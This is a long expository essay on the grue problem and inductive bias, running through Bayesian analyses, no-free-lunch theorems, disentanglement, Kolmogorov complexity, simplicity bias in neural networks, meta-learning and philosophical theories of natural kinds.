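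This works against someone who accepts all the physical facts we accept, including the colours of unseen emeralds. If they dispute those colours, they raise Roskies's challenge again, and Warren's response to that relies on scientific theories that people built partly by induction. Warren concedes that this background knowledge eventually needs its own explanation. The failure of "grue2020" also gives a reason to distrust "grue" only to someone who expects such failures to continue. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* retells a joke about the Anti-Inductivists, who believe that the future won't resemble the past and so treat their belief's past failures as a reason to keep it.

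### What the prior assumptions do

Sober puts the problem in terms of probability, using Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence that all the emeralds examined so far were green. P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. If all emeralds are green, E is certain, and if all emeralds are grue, E is equally certain. So P(E | H) is 1 for both hypotheses, and

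P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

Suppose "all green" starts with a probability of 0.1, "all grue" with 0.001, and the evidence E with 0.2. After E is observed, the probabilities of the two hypotheses rise to 0.5 and 0.005. Both are five times as probable as before, which contradicts Goodman's view that green emeralds confirm only one of them. "All green" is still a hundred times as probable as "all grue", as it was at the start.

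Predicting the next emerald is a separate problem. Imagine an urn that holds two balls, each drawn from a source that is half red and half green. The probability that both are green is 1/4. If we take out one ball and it is green, that probability rises to 1/2, but the other ball is still as likely to be red as green. The evidence has supported the generalisation and told us nothing about the next case. (Sober's version puts each ball back before the next draw. That makes the result inexact, since the same green ball can come up again.)

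For past emeralds to tell us about the next one, their colours must be correlated. Let p be the probability of E and q the probability, before the evidence, that the next emerald is green. Let c be their covariance, P(E and next green) − pq. Then

P(next green | E) = q + c/p.

The evidence raises the probability only if c is above zero, and makes green more likely than not only if c is greater than p(1 − 2q)/2. In the urn, c is zero. Emeralds are different if they share a microstructure that determines their colour. Sober suggests that this is what we really assume, but it is a substantive assumption about the world, including emeralds we haven't seen.

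A fair objection is that this only moves the question to where the assumptions come from. Sober largely agrees, and is suspicious of priors that are meant to be objective and known before any experience. Merely personal priors don't help either, because saying that we find "all green" more plausible only reports something about ourselves. Calling "all green" simpler adds nothing once someone has stated the relevant facts about emeralds. Sober thinks it is a mistake to demand a justification from past experience and pure reasoning alone, because they can't provide one.

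### How far does the symmetry go?

Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the novelty of Goodman's riddle depends entirely on the symmetry between the definitions of "green" and "grue". If every merit of "green" has a counterpart for "grue", no theory of induction can prefer one to the other. But ordinarily the symmetry does not extend very far, because gems of the same type generally share physical properties, including colour, and nothing similar is true of being grue.

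A critic can also redescribe that fact in the language of grue, and go on to translate chemistry, optics and eventually all of science. Norton replies that by then the two descriptions are probably of the same facts. Norton's example is a night when all lengths and times double and all masses halve. Gravity aside, the laws of physics and the numerical values of their constants stay the same. In the new description, an emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But every clock, prism and colour chart has changed to match, so no experiment could reveal the difference. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are green before that night and infrared after it" are therefore not rival predictions, and a good theory of induction shouldn't choose between them.

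This seems right about a complete translation, but someone who expects blue emeralds in 2030 disagrees with us about what a measuring instrument will read, so they are not offering a complete translation. As Norton says, facts about gems would then break the symmetry, but some of those facts are about gems that nobody has examined. Norton accepts that we know these facts through further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and regards the success of those inductions as part of Hume's old problem. On this view, Goodman refutes only the rule that lets us generalise from any predicate at all.

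### A learner that makes the grue prediction

A program can make the grue prediction without a change to its learning rule. Suppose we give it the year in which someone first examined each emerald, and a label of 1 for green or 0 for blue. The program predicts whichever label has been most common so far. All the labels are 1, so it predicts 1, meaning green, for an emerald first examined in 2031.

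Now suppose the two labels swap meanings from 2030 onwards. The code loses no information, because anyone who knows the year and the label can work out the colour.

| First examined | Colour | Ordinary label | Label that swaps in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | green | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | green | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | green | 1 | 1 |
| 2031 | not yet known | predicts 1, meaning green | predicts 1, meaning blue |

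The training data are the same in both codes, so the program does the same calculation and again predicts 1, but 1 now means blue. A more sophisticated learning rule would have the same problem, since nothing in its data would distinguish the codes. Recoding the inputs has a similar effect. If a program has learned to sort green and blue stones into separate trays, and the camera's codes for the two colours swap in 2030, it will put green stones seen after the swap in with the blue ones seen before it.

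Some recodings are harmless. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) defines a learner A as symmetric under a recoding g if

A(gD) = gA(D),

where D is the training data and A(D) is the predictor that the learner produces from it. In words, recoding the data and then learning gives the same result as learning first and then recoding the predictions. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have this symmetry when they learn to sort things into two classes and we exchange the two labels throughout. What they predict about the world stays the same.

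If a learner has this symmetry for the grue code and all its training data are early, its predictions about late emeralds cannot favor either green or blue. The code leaves early labels unchanged, so gD = D. Symmetry then requires A(D) = gA(D), which means that every prediction about a late emerald must equal its own reversal. If the learner gives green a probability of r, then r = 1 − r, so r = 1/2. Treating green and grue equally therefore leaves both colors equally probable, just as counting every predicate equally leaves every pair of birds equally similar.

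Engineers don't normally choose codes that swap in 2030, and a working camera gives much the same reading for the same light in any year. The encoding therefore favours the ordinary rule before training starts, whether or not anyone thought of it as a choice. But a grue-like problem can also arise with an ordinary code. In an example from *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs receives an image whose top-left pixel is yellow. If no training image had a yellow pixel there, the data fit both the ordinary rule and one that exchanges "cat" and "dog" whenever that pixel is yellow. Whether the network classifies the new image correctly depends on which rule it favours by default.

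A network may not project the same predicates as people by default. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects grue with features that image networks use but people cannot recognise. These features make the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. The paper suggests that people notice what green things have in common because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. Networks don't share that evolutionary history, and might project predicates that seem as contrived to us as "grue". Their strangeness wouldn't show that they predict new cases badly.

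### What the problem establishes

Data and logic alone do not settle the choice between "green" and "grue". Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that this difficulty affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because the evidence does not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the point to machine learning. Deductive logic does not guarantee any relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it hasn't, so the learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

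Many philosophers also conclude from the grue problem that there can be no purely formal logic of induction. Roberts disagrees, and hopes to treat all predicates alike and find the fault elsewhere in the grue inference. Explaining the fault would then require more than the rule of generalising from a sample, since that rule applies equally well to "green" and "grue".

Goodman's example leaves open whether something other than the record of past emeralds can favor "green" over "grue." Sober and Norton appeal to the physical make-up of gems, and the philosopher W. V. Quine held that "green," unlike "grue," names a natural kind. These claims go beyond that record, but they may be true. If they are, a learner whose assumptions fit them is more likely to be right about the next emerald.

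## What must a learner be given before data can teach it anything?

The grue problem compares one strange predicate with one ordinary one. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a result that covers all possible patterns. If every pattern is equally probable, all learning methods do only as well as random guessing, on average, on cases they have not seen. Researchers call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*.

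### Counting every possible pattern

Take three inputs, A, B and C, each with a label of yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees that A is "yes" and B is "no", and has to predict C. Two of the eight labellings still fit:

- A yes, B no, C yes
- A yes, B no, C no

Whether a learner predicts "yes" or "no", it is right in one of these two cases and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three ways of labelling A and B, so any rule that predicts the third label from the first two is right in exactly four of the eight labellings. If all eight are equally probable, its expected score is one half.

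Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method, including one that always expects the opposite of yesterday, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history.

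*Cross-validation* is the standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps whichever best predicts the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the worst. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the two procedures do equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible patterns. He does not recommend anti-cross-validation, but he argues that our confidence in cross-validation must rest on some assumption about which problems the world contains, and that nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

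What matters is how well a learner fits the problems it meets. Its expected score is

Σ P(f) × (the learner's score on f),

where f runs over the labellings and P(f) is the probability of each. Suppose C usually has the same label as A, so that the four labellings in which they match have a probability of 0.2 each and the other four have 0.05 each. A learner that copies A's label now scores 0.8, and one that reverses it scores 0.2. Setting every P(f) to 1/8 brings both back to one half.

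### The same count as the duckling theorem

A labelling assigns yes or no to each input, so it is a predicate in the sense used for the birds. Both theorems are proved by fixing a few of the answers, leaving the others free and counting the predicates that remain possible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call Watanabe's theorem a precursor of this version of no-free-lunch. The earlier observation that half the predicates shared by the two swans are also true of the duckling is itself a no-free-lunch result.

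But the equal weights have different meanings in the two theorems. The duckling theorem's weights are part of comparisons, which need not be true or false, while Wolpert's are probabilities. Giving each labelling a probability of 1/8 amounts to claiming that the labels of A and B carry no information about C's label, and that claim could be wrong.

The main complaint against the theorem is that the equal distribution it assumes already rules out learning. One group of critics, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, describe that distribution as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replies that he uses it as a mathematical tool and does not advocate it. He adds that it isn't enough to say the real distribution is unequal, because for every unequal distribution that favours a method there is another that favours its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer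 that Wolpert is now weighting the distributions themselves equally, and that he has not justified this either.

They seem to be right about this. But a weaker result holds without any averaging. For every rule that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. For example, whenever C differs from A, the learner that copies A fails and the learner that reverses A succeeds. So every such rule has an inductive bias, and no bias suits every situation.

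Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is less alarming than it sounds, because many standard methods take a *model* as input along with the data. A model is a set of hypotheses that the user is willing to consider, sometimes with a prior probability for each. We can justify some methods over others relative to a model. For example, picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data is better than picking the one with the most, if the data are plentiful and the set is not too rich. This defends learning theory against the charge that all methods are equally good, but it does not explain where the model comes from, and the model contains the weights.

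### Separate factors without labels

In these examples someone supplies the labels. Perhaps a learner could avoid adopting other people's categories by finding the divisions already present in raw data. One version of this idea is the search for *disentangled* representations, in which each separate cause of variation gets its own number. For pictures of a car, one number might represent the car's colour and another the camera angle.

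Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations unsupervised is impossible in general without an inductive bias. The simplest example is a dot on a screen.

Let z₁ be how far right the dot is and z₂ how far up. A program chooses each independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the dot. Now define two other quantities:

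u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These measure the dot's position along the two diagonals. Three facts about them follow:

- Each is a combination of independent normal variables, so each is normal, with mean 0.
- Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
- Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and two jointly normal variables with no covariance are independent.

So u and v are also two independent standard normal factors. We can recover the original pair as z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, so a program that started from u and v could draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. Moving the dot along one diagonal changes only one of u and v, but it changes both z₁ and z₂. Any other rotation of the axes also gives such a pair, so there are infinitely many.

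Most people will feel that "right" and "up" are the real factors. That feeling may come from gravity, or from the way screens arrange pixels, but it can't come from how the dots are distributed.

"Green" and "grue" are also definable from each other, but the color of an emerald found in 2030 could show which one applies. Here, without labels, even unlimited pictures of the same kind would leave the factors undetermined. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that with labels and unlimited data, even a method as crude as copying the label of the nearest known examples eventually gets the right answer.

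The general theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. They can always be reversibly remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same. If the factors are not normally distributed, the remixing may have to bend the axes as well as rotate them.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether methods in use at the time avoided the problem. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. These results cover only six related methods and artificial images. As Locatello and colleagues note, real data may have further structure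 that a suitable bias could exploit.

Several kinds of extra assumption restore a unique answer, including assumptions about the shape of the distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the dots fill a square, and the diagonal factors are no longer independent, because when u is at its maximum the dot is in a corner and v must be 0. A learner given that the factors are independent and not normal, and that the data are a linear mixture of them, can find them, apart from their order and scale. If it has to allow for non-linear mixing, the answer is again not unique.

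Time order can help too. Suppose the dot moves, with its two coordinates changing independently. Let r₁ be the correlation between z₁ at one moment and z₁ at the next, and r₂ the same for z₂. The covariance between u now and v a moment later is

(r₁ − r₂)/2.

If the dot drifts slowly sideways and jitters up and down, say with r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.1, this covariance is 0.4. The diagonal factors now predict each other across time and the original ones do not, which gives a learner a reason to prefer the originals. If both coordinates change at the same rate, the covariance is zero and the learner again has no reason to prefer either pair.

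Interventions are a third route. Pushing the dot to the right changes z₁ but not z₂, whereas it changes both u and v. This supports z₁ and z₂ over u and v only if the learner can assume that each push acts on a single factor, because a diagonal push would change only one of u and v.

These assumptions differ from a designer's taste because whether a dot drifts sideways is a fact about the dot, equally available to two observers who watch the same film. But both observers still have to assume that separate factors evolve separately.

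### Does simplicity decide?

A natural reply to these results is that a learner should prefer the simplest pattern that fits the data. Goodman objected that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the patterns, but a mathematical definition of simplicity limits this dependence.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of data x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the list itself prints them.

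The shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose that language L can run an interpreter for language M, and that the interpreter is c bits long. Then any program in M also works in L if we put the interpreter in front of it, so

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c.

The same argument works in the other direction, with another interpreter, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is the *invariance theorem*. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits and the data take a billion, the choice of language hardly affects the measured complexity.

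With little data, the choice of language can determine which hypothesis is more probable. A common proposal gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in one language and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30. The green hypothesis then starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. In a language with a basic word for "grue", the lengths could be swapped, which would reverse the odds. Each hypothesis's length would then differ by only 20 bits between the two languages, and the invariance theorem allows much larger differences. Emeralds examined before 2030 cannot change these odds, as the calculation with Bayes' theorem showed.

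Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two languages and then collect ever more data, the complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the data first, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which is sympathetic to the approach, concedes that for any continuation of a short sequence, some reference language predicts it. It proposes putting everything we already know, perhaps all of science, before the new data so that the sequence is never short.

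This would rule out many perverse languages. But somebody has to decide how to encode all of science, and Sterkenburg notes that two such predictors can disagree forever on some sequences. The ideal method also weighs every possible program by its length, which no computer can do, so real systems can at best approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the method's defenders cannot answer both objections at once. They say the choice of language does not matter because predictors agree in the long run, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

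### Simple data and simple networks

The argument from simplicity has a more practical form that needs no perfect language. Perhaps real data are simple in roughly the way that neural networks favour. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence that real data have this kind of simplicity and that neural networks favour it.

Very few of the patterns covered by Wolpert's theorem are simple. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks to predict the labels in image collections and tables of facts, then used the predictions to compress the labels. Even counting the compressed network and the decoding program, the labels of most of the datasets took up far less space than a plain list would, which would almost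 never happen with random labels.

They also converted tables of data on topics such as flight delays into "images", with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in these images had nothing to do with each other, yet the networks still predicted new cases well.

To test the second half of the claim, they measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigns to different number sequences. They generated the sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and used the length of the formula as the measure of complexity. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text, so it might have learned a human preference for simple sequences. But untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance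 would.

More recent work mostly agrees that the preference for simplicity exists before training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) examined small networks that compute yes-or-no functions. As Sterkenburg describes it, the researchers set the parameters at random many times and recorded how often each function came up. The frequency roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is the function's length after compression by a standard algorithm of the kind used for computer files. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises several such findings, including that pushing networks into a "chaotic" regime weakens the preference and worsens their predictions on new cases. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that a stronger preference for simplicity improves performance on images,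 but it separates types of image task instead of assuming that the preference helps equally with all of them.

Training can add to the preference. Engineers often penalise large parameters, and according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), this penalty alone creates a strong preference for functions with short programs.

The preference affects what the networks learn, because they could have learned something else. In a 2017 experiment, researchers gave an image network random labels and it fitted them almost perfectly, so the network's design does not exclude complicated patterns. When it learns from real labels, countless settings of its parameters would fit the training images equally well but disagree about new ones. Something other than fit to the training images must therefore determine which setting it learns.

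In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) accept that there is such a tie-breaker but object to what people conclude from calling it "simplicity". Older learning theory has theorems showing that if a *set* of hypotheses is simple, in the sense that it cannot fit every possible dataset, success on the training data is good evidence of success on new data. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single hypothesis, which depends on the language we write it in. They conclude that the choice of language is itself part of the bias.

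Suppose a learner predicts a quantity by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and has seen one example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and an outcome of 2. Any parameters that add up to 2 fit it. For linear predictors like this one, the usual training method, started from zero, picks the fit with the smallest sum of squares, which is w₁ = w₂ = 1. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the learner predicts 1. If x₂ is instead recorded in a unit ten times smaller, the same example becomes x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10. The smallest fit is then w₁ = 2/101 and w₂ = 20/101, and the prediction for the new case drops to about 0.02. The training method picks the smallest parameters both times, and only the unit has changed, as with the birds measured in metres and centimetres.

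Sterkenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that data are simple partly because of what people do to them. Scientists decide what to measure, standardise it and discard what does not fit, which may leave patterns that are easy for a machine to find. They do not think this fully explains the simplicity, since nobody arranged the language on the internet for machines to learn from.

The measurements still show that networks share a strong preference for simplicity, and that it suits much of the data people give them. Equal weighting could not explain this. But complexity in the GPT-3 experiment meant length in a language with addition, multiplication and whole-number division, and in the other experiment it meant length under one type of compression. The evidence supports a match between particular networks and particular data, but leaves open whether minds of other designs would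 share the preference.

### Can a learner learn its own bias?

Data might also supply the bias. Goodman suggested something like this in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. Suppose someone empties a few bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each contains a single colour, though the colour varies from bag to bag. If they then draw one black marble from a new bag, they can reasonably expect the rest to be black. Goodman called the claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour an *overhypothesis*. It is a hypothesis about which lower-level hypotheses to take seriously.

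Bayes' theorem handles this by putting probabilities on both levels. Suppose there are only two overhypotheses, each with a prior probability of 1/2:

- *Uniform*: each bag is all black or all white, with equal probability.
- *Mixed*: each marble in each bag is black or white independently, with equal probability.

Someone who draws one black marble from a bag, having drawn from no other bags, should give the next marble from that bag a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75 of being black. Suppose they first draw four marbles from another bag and all are white. The probability of this is 1/2 if bags are uniform and 1/16 if they are mixed, so the odds move to 8 to 1 in favour of "uniform". After three such bags, the odds are 512 to 1. If they then draw a black marble from a fourth bag, the next marble from that bag has a probability of about 0.999 of being black.

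The learner has learned from data that "from the same bag" deserves a large weight when predicting colour. The starting odds did not have to be right. Someone who gave "uniform" only one chance in a hundred would reach odds of about 5 to 1 after the same three bags, and 41 to 1 after a fourth. This is a good reason to think that learners with different biases can come to agree. But someone who gave "uniform" a probability of zero would never come to accept it, and neither would someone who had no concept of a bag. Grue-like rivals also reappear at the higher level, since "Bags are uniform if opened before 2030, and mixed otherwise" fits every bag opened so far.

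Machine learning has its own version, *meta-learning*, in which a system uses its experience of many tasks to choose how it will learn the next one. Choosing a method by cross-validation is a basic form of it. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, and the chosen model's error rate on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. This holds as long as the new cases come from the same source, even if none of the models is good. In Wolpert's random universe, every model would have an error rate of about one half, and the estimates would be close to that.

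Argenziano and Gilboa come closest to the question about weights, because what they ask a learner to find is a similarity function. In *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (2019), Argenziano and Gilboa describe someone who predicts an outcome y by averaging the outcomes of past cases, with more similar cases counting for more:

predicted y = Σ s(xᵢ, x)yᵢ / Σ s(xᵢ, x)

Here xᵢ is a past case, yᵢ is its outcome, and the similarity of two cases is

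s(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

Each wⱼ is the weight of one variable. The larger it is, the more closely two cases must match on that variable to count as similar. Predicting from similar cases is first-order induction, and learning the weights is *second-order induction*. To learn them, the learner removes each past case in turn, predicts it from the others, and looks for the weights that make these predictions most accurate, with a fixed penalty for each variable it uses.

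One of their examples has a single variable and four cases.

| Case | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

If w is 0, all cases are equally similar, as they are in the duckling theorem. The prediction for case 1 is the plain average of the other three outcomes, 2/3, but the true value is 0. The average squared error over the four cases is 0.44. Raising w to 1 makes the prediction for case 1 depend mostly on case 2, and the average squared error falls to about 0.001. So data can provide evidence against equal similarity when there is an outcome to predict.

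Learned weights also compensate for the choice of units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every squared difference by 10,000, and a weight 10,000 times smaller cancels this exactly.

Whether different people would learn the same weights depends on how much data they have. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that the answer is almost unique if there is a fixed list of variables, the outcome depends on them continuously, and the observations are numerous and independent. For a small enough penalty per variable, nearly all the best weightings use exactly the variables that affect the outcome. The sizes of the weights can still vary, but the predictions are nearly the same. In their example, experimenters can repeat a test of boiling water as often as they like, and they all learn that temperature and air pressure matter and that the experimenter's name does not.

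Their other example is predicting revolutions. There have been few revolutions, and historians can always think of another economic or military factor that might matter. With far more variables than cases, some set of variables will very probably fit the past almost perfectly by chance, and so will a different set. Because a weighting is penalized for each variable it uses, no best weighting uses both sets together. Two reasonable people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about which past revolutions resemble the present.

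Even if there is a unique best weighting, it may be too hard to find. With no limit on the number of variables, deciding whether any weighting achieves a given score is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof relies on the fixed penalty for each variable, and Argenziano and Gilboa say the result might not hold without it.

This is a partial success for neutrality between observers. In cases like boiling water, the evidence determines which variables count, whoever is looking. But the observers already share a list of variables, a formula for similarity, a measure of error and an outcome to predict. If someone cared about a different outcome, such as how the water tastes, the same procedure would give other weights. The choice of variables also matters. If an outcome depends only on how far right the dot is, a learner with z₁ and z₂ can give z₂ a weight of zero,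 but a learner with u and v can't isolate that position by changing the weights, because the formula has no term that combines u and v.

A learner could also learn which variables or measure of error to use by comparing the options across many problems, but that comparison would need its own list of candidates and standard of success. Wolpert considers using a record of past problems to learn which problems tend to occur, and shows that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to this learner too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the philosopher Samir Okasha's suggestion that such a regress of assumptions is less worrying than one huge assumption about nature, because each step relies only on a limited claim that we can then test. They doubt that this defeats the sceptic, but think it describes actual research better.

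In a real system, the regress stops at whatever the learner starts with and cannot revise. Evolution supplied most of that for animals. For a neural network, it comes from engineers and their budgets, and how much each matters is partly an open question. Goldblum and colleagues argue that the architecture (the network's layout) does more than the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its parameters) to make good solutions easy to find. They also point out that a transformer does a limited amount of calculation on each input, so it cannot run some short, useful programs.

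| What people supply | What this settles before training | What the network can then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input variables | Which differences can count at all; an unrecorded one has a weight of zero | Which recorded differences help, and in what combinations |
| Data selection | Which cases appear, how often, and whether their order in time is visible | The regularities among those cases |
| Objective | What the network has to predict, and how much each kind of error costs | Weights that reduce those errors |
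| Architecture | Which functions are possible, and which are common among random parameters | Which of those functions fit the data |
| Optimiser | Which of many equally good fits training tends to reach | The parameters of one such fit |
| Compute limit | How long training lasts and how much calculation each input gets | Patterns that are reachable within those limits |

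## Does nature itself favour some groupings over others?

A learner's starting point can suit the world well or badly. *Realists* about classification explain this by saying that some groupings reflect real divisions in the world, so the weights that match those divisions are correct. Such a grouping is called a *natural kind*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as a grouping that does not depend on humans. Gold is a standard example, since every gold atom has 79 protons regardless of human interests.

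If realists are right, someone who prefers "grue" to "green" is making a mistake about the world. W. V. Quine, David Lewis and Richard Boyd gave different accounts of what that mistake would be.

### Similarity that people inherit and then revise

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine considers how a child learns the word "yellow". After hearing adults call several things yellow, the child has to work out which new things to call yellow. If every pair of things seemed equally alike to the child, no number of examples would help. Quine concludes that children must have some standards of similarity from birth.

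By these standards, two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, so green emeralds form a kind and grue emeralds do not. "Swan or teapot" is not a kind either, because a swan is more like a goose, which is outside the grouping, than like a teapot, which is inside it. Quine also denies that the opposite of a projectible predicate must be projectible. Ravens are alike enough to generalise about, but non-ravens include emeralds, teapots and planets. In the full list of 256 bird predicates, by contrast, every predicate had the same weight as its opposite.

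Quine uses natural selection to explain why inborn standards of similarity suit the world. Animals that group things in ways that lead to bad predictions tend to die before they reproduce. The world therefore helped shape the weights in people's heads. Quine writes that natural selection dissolves "realism and idealism into each other" (quoted in Hubálek, 2025).

People also revise these weights. Quine, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), describes a gradual move from an animal sense of similarity towards standards based on scientific theory. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists group it with the kangaroo because of its ancestry. Colour also loses importance, because it stands out to human eyes but hardly features in basic physics. Quine's defence of "green" is therefore modest, since green has a large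 weight in standards that have served people well so far but a much smaller one in the scientific standards that replace them.

### Weights from fundamental physics

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) starts from something close to the duckling theorem. Like Goodman's argument, it treats any class of things as a property. Lewis writes, "Properties carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." The number of properties two things share therefore cannot distinguish perfect duplicates from things that are nothing alike.

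Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as *natural*. These properties make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. Armstrong's theory of sparse properties is similar, but Lewis allows degrees of naturalness. The perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, and Lewis expects physics to identify them. Charge is a likely example. In later work, Lewis proposed that any other property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of "negatively charged", which Lewis would call much more natural than "negatively charged or part of a spoon".

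"Swan or teapot" ranks below "swan" for the same reason, since its definition contains the whole definition of "swan" and more. "Grue" ranks below "green" because its definition needs green, blue and a date. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen cannot reverse this ranking by taking those words as basic, because Lewis measures the length of definitions in a language whose basic words name the perfectly natural properties, and the world determines which properties those are. If Lewis is right, there is a correct reference language for measuring the simplicity of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* adds that naturalness, as its defenders understand it, would have been the same if no intelligent life had ever existed.

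To find out which properties are natural, Lewis looks to the laws of nature. Lewis thinks the laws are the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. But simplicity is too easy to get if any vocabulary is allowed:

- Take any theory S, however complicated.
- Define F as a predicate that applies to everything in a world where S is true, and to nothing in any other world.
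- The single axiom "everything is F" now implies all of S.

Lewis's remedy is to require that the axioms mention only perfectly natural properties, so scientists have to discover the laws and the natural properties together. Physicists had reason to believe in the "colours" of quarks, for example, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without them.

### Everyday resemblance

Fundamental properties are a strange basis for the resemblances people notice. Swans and teapots are both made of electrons and quarks, and an electron has the same charge and mass in either. Two swans are also alike in shape, anatomy and behaviour. The philosopher Elanor Taylor's *Naturalness* reports that Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2004 for dropping the link between sparse properties and fundamental physics. Biologists explain a great deal without mentioning quarks, and this does not seem to make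 their explanations worse.

Lewis can answer that "swan" is natural to a lesser degree. This works only if the lengths of definitions can be compared, and Theodore Sider worries that "green" and "grue" may both need infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental properties. In that case they would again be equally natural.

The problem is worse for "green" because surfaces that reflect light in physically different ways can look the same colour. Daniel Mario Weger argues in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022) that the only thing uniting the different patterns of reflection we count as one colour is that they look the same to us. If he is right, green things seem to belong together largely because of how humans see. "Green" could still be more natural than "grue", but it would be an odd example of a division that does not depend on humans.

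Even if we knew how natural every property was, we would still need a way to turn this into a similarity score. One proposal discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy measures how different two things are by adding up the naturalness of every property that only one of them has. Three triangles, each with two sides of 1 metre, illustrate a problem with this. The third side is 1 metre in triangle A, 1.01 metres in B and 1.1 metres in C. Only A is equilateral, which is a very natural property. The proposal may therefore put A farther from B than B is from C, although the third sides of A and B differ by 1 centimetre and those of B and C by 9.

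### Traits with a common cause

For Boyd, a natural kind is a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of traits that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. This theory does not require a list of fundamental properties. Swans have feathers, webbed feet and long necks because of how they inherit genes and develop from eggs. No single trait is essential, so a swan can be black or lose a foot and still be a swan.

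On this account, a predicate deserves weight if it picks out things that share such a mechanism, as "swan" does. The predicate "swan or teapot" doesn't qualify, so finding feathers on the swans gives us no reason to expect them on the teapots.

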